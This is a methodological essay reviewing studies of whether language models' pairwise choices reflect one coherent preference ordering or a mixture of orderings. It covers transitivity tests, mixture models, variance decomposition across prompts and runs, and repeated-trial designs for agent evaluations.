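In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and added up the counts. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the pairs likely to be most informative.

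They then fitted Thurstone's model and tested the scores on choices left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with model scale. Larger models also favored one option more strongly, and the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% for the largest. A linear readout of the network's internal activity predicted the scores, and in large models it did so almost as well as the direct fit. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-scoring outcome more than 60% of the time.

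The fitted model gives each outcome its own mean and spread, so a violation of strong transitivity isn't evidence against it, but a clear violation of moderate transitivity would be.

A good fit proves less than it seems to, partly because the accuracy score only checks whether the fitted scores predict which option the model picks more often. If they rank A above B, the prediction counts as correct whether the model picks A 51% or 99% of the time. Suppose a coalition had two subagents with exactly opposite rankings of all 500 outcomes, and one of them controlled 60% of runs. The majority choice would always follow that subagent's ranking, so a single set of scores could predict every majority choice correctly even though the coalition pursued the opposite goal in 40% of runs.

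The low rate of cycles is hard to interpret for a different reason. An agent with a single ordering produces fewer cycles when it is more decisive. If each answer is drawn from the choice probability for that pair, a unified Luce agent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69 produces a cycle 22% of the time, while one with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.997 does so 0.5% of the time.

The models' decisiveness is probably the better evidence against frequent goal-switching. If a model picks A over B in 95% of runs, subagents that rank B above A and choose without error controlled at most 5% of those runs. But Mazeika and colleagues report average confidence, so answers could still be split on a minority of pairs. They also asked models to state each preference as a single letter, which differs from what an agent does over a long task.

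### A test for one ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks required judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, with the people taken from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. The other two tested factual knowledge of which of two US cities has more inhabitants and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers gave each model all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt, several times each.

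Their measure of inconsistency starts by sorting the items by their average share of wins. For every three items i, j and k in that order, it records how far the observed share for i over k falls short of what strong transitivity requires, and then averages over the set T of all such triples:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(\hat p_{ij},\hat p_{jk})-\hat p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

With a finite number of runs, D comes out above zero even for an agent that satisfies strong transitivity. The outer maximum includes every shortfall but treats every surplus as zero, so random errors can't cancel. Suppose the true probabilities are all 0.6, which strong transitivity just allows, and the evaluator runs each pair 100 times. Each observed share then has a standard error of 0.049. Two times out of three, the share for i over k will not be the largest of the three, and the measure will register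 a violation. The spurious deficit will average about 0.04 with 100 runs per pair and 0.004 with 10,000.

The raw value of D therefore means little without an estimate of how large it would be by chance. To get one, Chawla and colleagues fit a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win shares into a choice probability. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. They use it to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers per pair as the real one, and compute D for each. The excess is the real D minus the average simulated D.

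Within each combination of prompt and order, the excess was significant at the 5% level for every model and task listed, but its size varied widely. The median over the eight combinations was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas it was 0.092, meaning that the share of choices for i over k fell short by nine percentage points more than chance would explain.

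Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices, but this holds only for random-utility models with equal noise. They cite Mazeika and colleagues' model as an example of the approach they reject, yet it allows unequal noise and can produce a large D. Repeating the procedure with moderate instead of strong transitivity would test that model.

Some of the data look inconsistent with a single noisy ordering. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If the true probabilities match this pattern, no single ordering with normal noise can produce it, however much the amount of noise differs between options. However, this is one triple out of 19,600, and it was picked as an illustration.

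Fixing the prompt and the order rules out mixing prompts as the cause of the violations. But within a fixed order the same item of each pair always comes first, and a bias toward the first position can then break strong transitivity by itself. Take a Luce agent whose scores for items 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 1, and let the first position add 1 to an item's score. When the lower-numbered item always comes first, the agent picks item 1 over item 2 in 62% of runs, 2 over 3 in 62%, and 1 over 3 in only 50%. Averaging over both orders removes the violation. The agent then picks 3 over 2 in 60% of runs, 2 over 1 in 60%, and 3 over 1 in 69%, as expected from a single ordering.

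The main analysis pools both orders and rejects a single ordering in nearly all cases, but it also pools the prompts. Averaging the two orders within one prompt would address both problems. The result would probably hold, since the prompts differ only slightly.

Labels are a bigger concern. The program labels the two options with random letters, but the algorithm, as published, draws the letters once per pair and keeps them for all prompts and both orders. If a model slightly favors Q over J, its answers about that pair are biased in the same direction in all eight conditions, and the bias looks like a preference between the items. Chawla and colleagues mention that one could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrate on prompts and order. Drawing new letters for every query would be an easy fix.

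### Fitting several orderings

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model is a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text and the feedback that later shaped it come from millions of people with incompatible values, so its answers might come from several perspectives, each consistent in itself. They offer this only as a description of behaviour and make no claim about mechanism.

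Their statistical model is a mixture of Bradley-Terry models with some coin-tossing added:

$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

For each answer, the model draws a component k with probability $\pi_k$. The component tosses a fair coin with probability $\alpha_k$ and otherwise chooses by its own scores $\theta$. Suppose the purchasing agent has two components, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and each tosses a coin 10% of the time. The first scores the cheap supplier 3 points above the low-emission one, and the second scores it 3 points below. The first component then picks the cheap supplier 91% of the time and the second 9%, so the agent picks it 58% of the time.

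The fit allows up to five components and reports their effective number, which is the exponential of the entropy of their weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.96, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38, and five equal weights give 5.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
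| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The values of 4.9 are better read as "many" than as a count, because they are almost at the ceiling of five, where the method also recovers known components less well in simulations.

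Data from people provide a rough check on the method. The Moral Machine answers come from a crowd, so they should contain several orderings. The fit finds three, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ordering with the most weight places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals, and the second is roughly the reverse. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the top-weighted human one (a rank correlation of 0.68). Gemma 3 12B has two orderings, and neither resembles either of the main human ones.

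A five-component mixture has many more parameters than a single ordering, so it will always fit the same data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the models to four of them and predicted the choices in the fifth. These predictions can succeed only if an item's scores carry over to pairings left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

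On city populations and jokes, the mixture's advantage was small or absent. The paper attributes this to the fits having nearly one component on those tasks, but it reports counts well above one for four of the seven models on populations and five on jokes. In those cases, the extra orderings apparently did little to improve prediction. The comparison also omitted the most interesting alternative, a single ordering with a separate spread for each item. For 50 items, that model has about 100 parameters, while the five-component mixture has more than 250. The results don't show which would have predicted better.

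Models with more violations of strong transitivity also don't consistently have more mixture components. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses of violations over the single-ordering simulation (0.077), but its fitted mixture had only one component, meaning one ordering. Gemma 4 31B had only one component on the moral dilemmas, with an excess of 0.033.

### Several orderings of city populations

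The factual tasks matter most for the question of subagents, because it is hard to think of competing goals that would make a model call Denver larger than Chicago in some runs and smaller in others. Averaged over the seven models, the effective number of orderings is 2.3 for city populations and 2.4 for half-lives, compared with 2.0 for jokes. If each fitted ordering counted as a goal, these models would have more competing goals when judging city populations than when judging jokes, which seems implausible.

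DeepSeek-R1 14B shows how this can happen. In its largest component, Denver ranks 41st out of the 50 cities. In two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, it ranks third, nearly level with New York. Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the United States. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples in the task. Qwen 2.5 14B shows a similar pattern for Louisville.

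In its written reasoning, the model might recall a figure for Denver's whole metropolitan area in one run and a figure that is far too low in another. In each run it compares the numbers correctly, and its only goal is to give the right answer. Across many runs, its answers would fit two orderings that differ mainly in where they put Denver. The cause is a capability limit, but the answers would show the same pattern as if subagents were taking turns.

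Chawla and colleagues call the pattern in factual tasks structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They reserve the "parliament" reading for moral and aesthetic tasks, where they interpret the components as systems of value. That division is reasonable, but it is based on the subject matter of the questions, since the fit itself doesn't distinguish confusions from values. Moral answers can contain structured confusion too. In the dilemma, the model has to choose which person to sacrifice. If it sometimes misread the question and chose whom to save, its answers would show a second ordering that exactly reverses the first.

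The number of orderings doesn't fall steadily as a model's knowledge increases. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives make several distinct kinds of error, while models with almost no knowledge of them default to a single uninformative ordering. If so, a single ordering could come from a model with thorough knowledge of the subject or from one with almost none.

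They also note that their method can't separate several orderings from correlated noise, where whatever raises the value of one item in a given run also raises the value of similar items. For example, an agent might have average Thurstone scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise on A and B might have a correlation of 0.95 because they are nearly the same joke. The shared noise cancels when A is compared with B, so A wins 83% of the time. B beats C 58% of the time and A beats C 66%, below the 83% that strong transitivity requires, even though the agent's average scores never change.

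Chawla and colleagues suggest modelling the correlations explicitly. That helps only if we assume a form for the noise, because otherwise noisy scores and a mixture of orderings are mathematically equivalent. If the noise is normal, moderate transitivity always holds, with or without correlations, which is another reason to rerun their test with the moderate condition.

### Choices that fit no mixture

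Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts is morally worse. Each act violates one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. In one pair, a runner takes a shortcut in a marathon and an employee jokes to competitors about his company's bad year. The acts are grouped into six blocks, from severe to mild, and each block appears in both presentation orders. That makes 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all.

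Instead of sampling answers, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token, with reasoning switched off. This gives an exact choice probability for that prompt, with no sampling noise, so they needed no significance tests.

In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices fit a single ordering, with the model choosing the higher-ranked option at least half the time on every pair. Only 8 sets (13%) fit a single ordering when the threshold was 90% on every pair, and 13 (22%) fit some mixture of orderings. GPT-5.2's choices fit a single ordering most often, in 10 of its 12 sets at the 50% threshold and 6 at the 90% threshold. No set from Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash fit a mixture.

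These percentages are not comparable, because some of the tests are much easier to pass by chance. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 choices, they would all fit a single ordering only 0.24% of the time, so 60% shows a great deal of structure.

The mixture test is strict when choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose the agent mostly follows the ordering ABC. By the triangle inequality, the share of runs in which it picks C over A can't exceed the share in which it picks B over A plus the share in which it picks C over B. Shares of 3%, 1% and 1%, respectively, would fail. At least three sets, two from GPT-5.2 and one from Llama 4, agree with a single ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair but still fit no mixture. Wasson and colleagues record only whether a set passes, so a set that misses by one percentage point counts the same as one that is strongly cyclic. Measuring the distance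 from the nearest mixture would be much more informative.

Presentation order had a large effect. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In the most severe block, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the violations from worst to least bad as

- liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty in the original order
- loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty in the reversed order.

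The second list is the first in reverse, apart from one swap between neighbours. It is also the only decisive ordering that Grok produced in any set. If the pairs followed a fixed list of principles, a model that always named the first act would pass all three tests perfectly, and its ranking would reverse whenever the presentation order did. Orderly choices in one presentation order are therefore weak evidence that the model ranks values at all.

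When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models then fit both a single weak ordering and a mixture, and their rankings were almost identical, with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini fit a mixture after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had.

If every set of choices fits a mixture of orderings, their average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. The average can also fit when none of the sets do. For example, if an agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always makes the opposite choices in another, no mixture of orderings fits either set. Their average is 50% for every pair, which a mixture does fit.

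Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artefact and say that it matches none of the separate sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2. In their list of rankings, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as its ranking for the fourth severity block, in both presentation orders.

The word "artefact" may also be too strong for part of what happened. Averaging over severity blocks combines answers about different acts, so an ordering that appears only then is weak evidence about any one choice. Averaging over the two presentation orders of the same acts is the normal way to cancel a preference for one position, and may reveal an existing ordering. The paper averages over both at once. The 60 sets are public, so anyone could average over only the two presentation orders within each block and count how many of the 30 results fit an ordering.

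### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers' results can be correct for their own data. Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture of orderings predicts better than a single Bradley-Terry ordering, while Wasson and colleagues test whether a mixture can reproduce a set of probabilities exactly. A mixture can easily predict better than a single ordering without reproducing the probabilities exactly.

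Both hypotheses that Chawla and colleagues compare are special cases of the one that Wasson and colleagues reject. A mixture of orderings can reproduce the pairwise probabilities of a Bradley-Terry ordering, a fair coin, or any blend of the two. Probabilities that no mixture of orderings can produce are therefore incompatible with both one Bradley-Terry ordering and a mixture of five. If the choices about jokes and cities also break the triangle inequality, the five-component model is a useful approximation of some other process.

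The results also differ because the studies pool answers differently. Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to answers from all four prompts and both presentation orders together, and half of the prompts for the joke task include an instruction to play a professional comedian. If the model prefers different jokes when playing the comedian, the pooled answers contain two preference orderings that come from the experimenters' prompts. Wasson and colleagues keep each presentation order separate, so they don't create a mixture by averaging across orders, but any preference for one position remains in every set of answers.

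The difference may also come from how the papers read the answer. Some of the seven open-weight models write out reasoning first, so a random early step can decide which figure or principle the rest of the run relies on. First-token probabilities are measured before any reasoning, so a tendency to take different approaches in different runs cannot develop. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen 2.5 14B answers without such reasoning and has some of the highest component counts. The papers also share no model and hardly any questions, so differences between models or topics could account for a lot.

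An experiment could separate these causes by changing them one at a time. It would use open-weight models that can answer with or without reasoning, and five options, so that the triangle inequalities are a complete test. For each of the ten pairs, the experimenter would read the first-token probabilities and sample 400 answers without reasoning and 400 with it. Each set would show the pair in each order half the time, with one prompt and new labels every time. At a choice probability near 0.6, 400 answers give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points per pair and 4 for the triangle sum, so violations of ten points or more would be distinguishable from sampling error.

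If the choices violate the triangle inequality without reasoning but satisfy it with reasoning, the disagreement comes from how the answer is read. If they satisfy it only after the experimenter pools prompts or orders, the disagreement comes from the pooling. If the inequality always holds, the experimenter could test whether a mixture of orderings predicts held-out choices better than a single ordering with a separate spread for each option. The same models should also answer factual questions in the same format, because finding several orderings equally often for values and for city sizes would not be evidence of several goals. A sharper version would ask for all ten choices in one episode, because the existing data don't show whether a run that puts Denver near the top in one comparison also does so in the next.

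### Making one option better by degrees

A fitted set of scores should also predict how a model's choices change when an option changes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test Mazeika and colleagues' claim this way. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For instance, the purchasing agent shouldn't pick the cheap supplier less often after that supplier cuts its price and changes nothing else.

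They turned each statement from the earlier study into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 audited the ladders, which left 100 out of 146. Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair (ten in each order) at temperature zero. This produced 3,000 curves per model, one for each ladder and comparison statement, showing how often the model chose each version. The curves should never fall as the version becomes more desirable.

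On average, 59.5% of the curves passed. The best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did not consistently score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The models could tell which version was better. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time.

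The pass rate is a crude measure. A curve fails if the win rate drops at any step by even one answer out of 20. If the true win rates of two neighbouring steps were 50% and 55% and the 20 answers were independent, the better version would win fewer comparisons about 32% of the time. Answers at temperature zero vary less than that, but the pass rate doesn't account for the remaining variation. But a completely flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 has flat curves, and with reasoning only 58% of them show a significant trend, so part of its high score comes from comparisons in which the size of the improvement made no difference. A version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant has the lowest score, 10.1%, and many of its curves are orderly but slope downward.

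Turn-taking between subagents can't easily explain a falling curve. If every subagent prefers the better version, each one picks it against any rival at least as often as it would pick the worse version, and so does the whole agent, whichever subagent is in control. Only subagents that prefer the worse version can cause a drop. The triangle inequality limits the drop to the share of runs in which the agent picks the worse version over the better one directly. Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality, so the same limit holds for a single ordering with normal noise.

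The ceiling is low in these data. The models err on 2.7% of pairs. Even if all those errors fell on neighbouring steps, which make up 6 of the 21 pairs in a ladder, the models would pick the worse of two neighbours only about 9% of the time. An average drop of more than nine percentage points would therefore count against both Mazeika and colleagues' single set of scores and subagents with fixed orderings that take turns. However, a five-point drop, which is one answer out of 20, lowers the pass rate as much as a fifty-point drop. Counting only the drops that exceed the ceiling would make this the most demanding of the tests so far and would need no new queries.

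## Repeating the same trial to measure reliability

A win rate based on 20 repeated answers is hard to interpret without knowing what could have changed from one answer to the next. When someone runs an agent twice on what looks like the same task, any of these may differ:

- the random draw of tokens
- rounding in the arithmetic on the provider's servers
- the model, if the provider updates it without saying so
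- the wording of the instruction
- the order of the options
- the environment, such as search results or a database that an earlier run altered

An evaluator can fix the wording and the order, and can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. Rounding differences are harder to remove. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order of addition can change because the hardware works in parallel and because servers process several users' requests together. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) points to both causes. If two tokens are almost tied for the top score, a tiny difference determines which one the model writes, and all the later tokens depend on that choice.

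The size of this effect varies between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents five times at temperature zero on each of 20 questions that require looking up several facts. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and GPT-5 averaged 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, repeating the same sequence each time. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) cites Yuan and colleagues, who measured standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not replace repeating the trial, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also stresses.

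### Giving each source a share of the variation

To find out how much each source contributes, an evaluator can vary several of them in a crossed design, where every level of one factor meets every level of the others. The company could write several versions of the purchasing agent's instruction, use each version with each of several orders, and run every combination more than once. Let $Y_{ivr}$ be 1 if the agent picks the cheap supplier for order $i$ under wording $v$ in run $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

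$$Y_{ivr}=\mu+\alpha_i+\phi_v+(\alpha\phi)_{iv}+\rho_{ivr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall share of cheap choices, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of the order, $\phi_v$ is the effect of the wording on all orders alike, and $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ is the effect of a wording on one particular order. $\rho_{ivr}$ is the remaining variation between runs with the same order and wording. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of $Y$.

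Psychologists developed this approach, called generalizability theory, to study exams and human raters. Messing adapts it to language models by adding terms for the temperature, the model and their interactions. He counts an agent's harness (the program around the model that supplies the tools and the system prompt) as part of the wording.

Suppose the variances are 0.08 for orders, 0.01 for wordings, 0.03 for the interaction between them and 0.12 for runs. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a yes-or-no choice that goes one way 60% of the time. Half of that variance is between identical runs, and a sixth comes from wording, either alone or through its interaction with order.

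A reliability coefficient turns these components into one number. The one used here, written Φ, is the share of the variance in an order's average score that comes from real differences between orders, when each average covers V wordings with R runs each:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha+\dfrac{\sigma^2_\phi+\sigma^2_{\alpha\phi}}{V}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_\rho}{VR}}$$

A single run gives Φ = 0.08/0.24 = 0.33. Ten runs with one wording raise it to 0.61, but more runs with that wording cannot raise it above 0.67. Ten runs split evenly across five wordings give 0.80.

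Repeating a fixed prompt can make a measurement look perfectly reliable when it isn't. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a language model that grades each of 210 responses under three phrasings of the grading instruction. In one scenario, a response always gets the same grade under the same phrasing, so a simple retest would find no inconsistency. The crossed design still detects the effect of phrasing and gives a Φ of 0.865.

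The opposite mistake is to vary the wording without repeating any trials. If each combination is run only once, the interaction can't be separated from run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) has this design, so it treats the share it attributes to wording as an upper bound. The highest-order interaction in Hardy and Kim's *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) is mixed with noise for the same reason. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs each combination three times to avoid this problem.

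Reliability coefficients also depend on which tasks the evaluator includes. The usual coefficient for agents, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in single runs that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that it reflects the spread of task difficulty as well as the agent's consistency. If the purchasing agent picks the cheap supplier 60% of the time on every order, the coefficient is zero. If the evaluator adds an equal number of orders on which the agent never picks the cheap supplier, the coefficient rises to 0.09/0.21 = 0.43, although the agent is still just as inconsistent on the original orders. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) addresses a related problem by subtracting each task's average before pooling tasks, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for differences between agent configurations.

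For the question of subagents, the decomposition is mainly useful for ruling out explanations. If the 60/40 split disappears once the wording is fixed, it can be explained without subagents taking turns between identical runs. Any variation that remains in the run component is as ambiguous as the original split.

### What repeated measurements have found

The amount of run-to-run noise in language models depends on what is measured. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and running each one 100 times per model. In the same set of responses, differences between runs of the same model and prompt made up 11% of the variance in the originality of ideas, but 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and 4% in number.

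It also matters whether the shares of variance refer to single answers or to averages. Messing had three models judge whether 141 responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and repetition for less than 0.5%. But noise between repetitions mostly cancels in an average, and Messing notes that it is a large component for single items. On a knowledge test, he found that asking every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a better use of the same budget. Cutting repeats therefore makes sense when estimating average accuracy, but they are needed to test for goal-switching, which is a claim about single runs.

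Seulki Lee's *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) is the most direct retest of values. Lee gave eight models forced choices between values such as security and universalism, at temperature zero. Each condition had five variants, and the model wrote its own dilemma for each variant before choosing. All five choices agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of conditions, depending on the model. When Lee gave the models a subset of the questions again three to four weeks later, 91.7% to 98.6% of the choices were the same. Lee concludes that the instability comes mostly from the variants, not random noise.

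The two sets of published percentages overstate the contrast, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. A set of five that isn't unanimous splits 4–1 or 3–2, so 60% or 40% of its pairs still agree. Agreement between pairs of variants must therefore lie between 74% and 88%, which is still lower than on the retest.

The conclusion about noise is weaker because temperature zero had already removed the largest source of it. The variants also tell different stories, and it can be reasonable to choose differently when the story changes. Differences in the retest, three to four weeks later, could come from rounding or from updates to the models. A second retest within the hour would help separate the two.

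Other results also depend on what the researchers varied. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and found that most models were about as consistent as people across alternate forms of a test. But the same models often changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls the findings on reliability mixed.

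Comparing the reliability of models and people needs particular care because studies may measure the two differently. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports retest correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 for people, but for models it reports the variance of scores over 100 runs. A retest correlation shows whether people keep their positions relative to one another, which can't be calculated from the spread of one model's scores.

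### Asking twice in one stretch

Birnbaum's true-and-error model gets more out of repetition by asking the same question twice in one stretch, with unrelated questions in between. As Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, sets it out, a person's true preference stays the same within a stretch but may change between stretches. Let p be the share of stretches in which the person truly prefers A, and let e, which is below one half, be the probability of an error on any one answer. Errors are independent of each other. Then

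$$P(AA)=p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2$$

$$P(BB)=(1-p)(1-e)^2+pe^2$$

$$P(AB)+P(BA)=2e(1-e)$$

The last line doesn't contain p because two answers in one stretch differ only when exactly one of them is an error. The rate of reversals therefore measures only the error rate.

Suppose the purchasing agent receives the same order twice in each of 100 episodes, with other work in between. It picks the cheap supplier (A) both times in 54 episodes, the low-emission supplier (B) both times in 36, and one of each in 10. Setting 2e(1 − e) = 0.10 gives e = 0.053. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (2p − 1)(1 − 2e) = 0.54 − 0.36, so p = 0.60.

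If five of the ten reversals go in each direction, the agent picks A in 59% of all its answers. Independent draws at that rate would produce about 48 reversals (2 × 0.59 × 0.41 × 100), nearly five times as many as the agent made. An agent that is nearly indifferent and decides afresh each time would be very unlikely to reverse only ten times.

The model also makes one testable prediction, because it has two parameters and a table of AA, AB, BA and BB has three free numbers. Under the model, AB and BA should be equally common. If nine of the ten reversals went from A to B, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since ten fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly only 2% of the time.

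The word "true" can mislead here, because p is the share of stretches spent in any state that favors A, whether or not that state is a goal. Take the version of the purchasing agent that wants low emissions but converts the units correctly in only 40% of episodes. If it does the conversion once per episode and reuses the figure, its two answers always match. The fit gives e = 0 and p = 0.60, which looks like two subagents that never make errors, even though the agent has one goal and often converts the units incorrectly.

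### Fresh runs have nothing to remember

Birnbaum designed the model for people, whose moods and memories carry over from one question to the next. Fresh runs of an unchanged AI model in an unchanged environment, however, are independent draws with the same choice probability P, so any particular series of n runs with k choices of A has probability $P^k(1-P)^{n-k}$. The order of the answers therefore contains no information, and repeating one question in fresh contexts only improves the estimate of P.

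Pairing fresh runs shows how this affects the true-and-error model. At P = 0.6, an average of 48 pairs in 100 will disagree, and the best fit is p = 1 and e = 0.4, which means one true preference and frequent errors. The fit is the same if each run starts by randomly selecting one of two subagents that never make errors. The model is useful only if both questions are in the same episode.

Dependence between fresh runs points to a cause outside the agent's choice process. If the agent picks the cheap supplier in 40 of the first 50 runs and 20 of the last 50, the gap is about four standard errors. The likely explanation is that the provider changed the model or the environment changed. Mehta lists three requirements for keeping runs independent: a separate call to the model each time, a new random seed, and tools that don't store anything. A database that earlier runs have modified would violate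 the last requirement. Mixing the order of the experimental conditions also helps, because a model update then affects all of them instead of just the later ones.

### Eight thousand runs

An agent leaves a record of its steps as well as its answer, and Mehta used these records to study where repeated runs diverge. He ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, for a total of 8,000 runs at temperature 0.7. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give an answer.

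| Model | Different action sequences per 10 runs | Correct, at most 2 sequences | Correct, at least 4 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% |

The questions a model answers inconsistently are mostly hard ones, and Mehta calls difficulty the primary confound. After adjusting for difficulty, he still finds a link between inconsistency and failure for three of the four models, but not for Claude (a correlation of 0.01). He measures difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under study, so the adjustment may also remove some of the real link.

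These data can be explained without competing goals. Every question has a right answer and the agents presumably all try to find it, yet Llama takes about four different routes in ten runs. Different routes to the same answer are therefore weak evidence of different goals. Consistency doesn't prove competence either, since on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took at most two routes and its most common answer was wrong.

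Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Mehta writes that the first search query largely determines the rest of the run. The query and its results stay in the transcript, so they keep affecting later steps, as the purchasing agent's opening plan does.

### Copying the last answer, and how to check for it

A subagent would have to stay in charge in the same way, because the network computes its internal activity from the text so far. For the price subagent to stay in control throughout an episode, something in the transcript has to keep it there, such as a plan, a stated reason, a search result, or reasoning that the provider hides from the user. For it to stay in control across episodes, the agent needs an external memory, such as a file of notes.

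The low rate of reversals is ambiguous because the transcript contains the agent's first answer. Suppose a unified agent is nearly indifferent and picks A with probability 0.59. When the order comes up again, it copies its earlier answer 79% of the time and otherwise chooses again with the same probabilities. The expected result is 54 AA, 36 BB and 10 reversals, the same table as before. More episodes wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts, because they predict the same frequencies.

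Editing the transcript would help. The evaluator stops each episode just before the second question and copies the transcript. In the copy, the evaluator changes the first choice wherever it appears, including in order confirmations, but leaves the plan and the reasoning alone. The original and the edited copy then both continue with the second question, a comparison researchers can't run with people.

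In the example, the agent picks A the second time in 54 of the 59 episodes that began with A (92%) and in 5 of the 41 that began with B (12%). An experimenter could then change the first choice to B in the episodes that began with A. If the agent copies its first choice, the share picking A on the second question should drop from 92% to about 12%. If the plan or the reasoning determines the second choice, the share should stay near 92%. With 50 transcripts in each group, the standard error is about four or five percentage points, so these outcomes would be easy to tell apart. A share in between would suggest that both copying and the plan or reasoning affect the choice.

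The reverse edit, which keeps the first choice but replaces the plan, is also useful because it shows whether the plan has an influence of its own. The evaluator can also find where the choice becomes mostly settled by forking the transcript earlier, such as right after the plan, and continuing from there many times.

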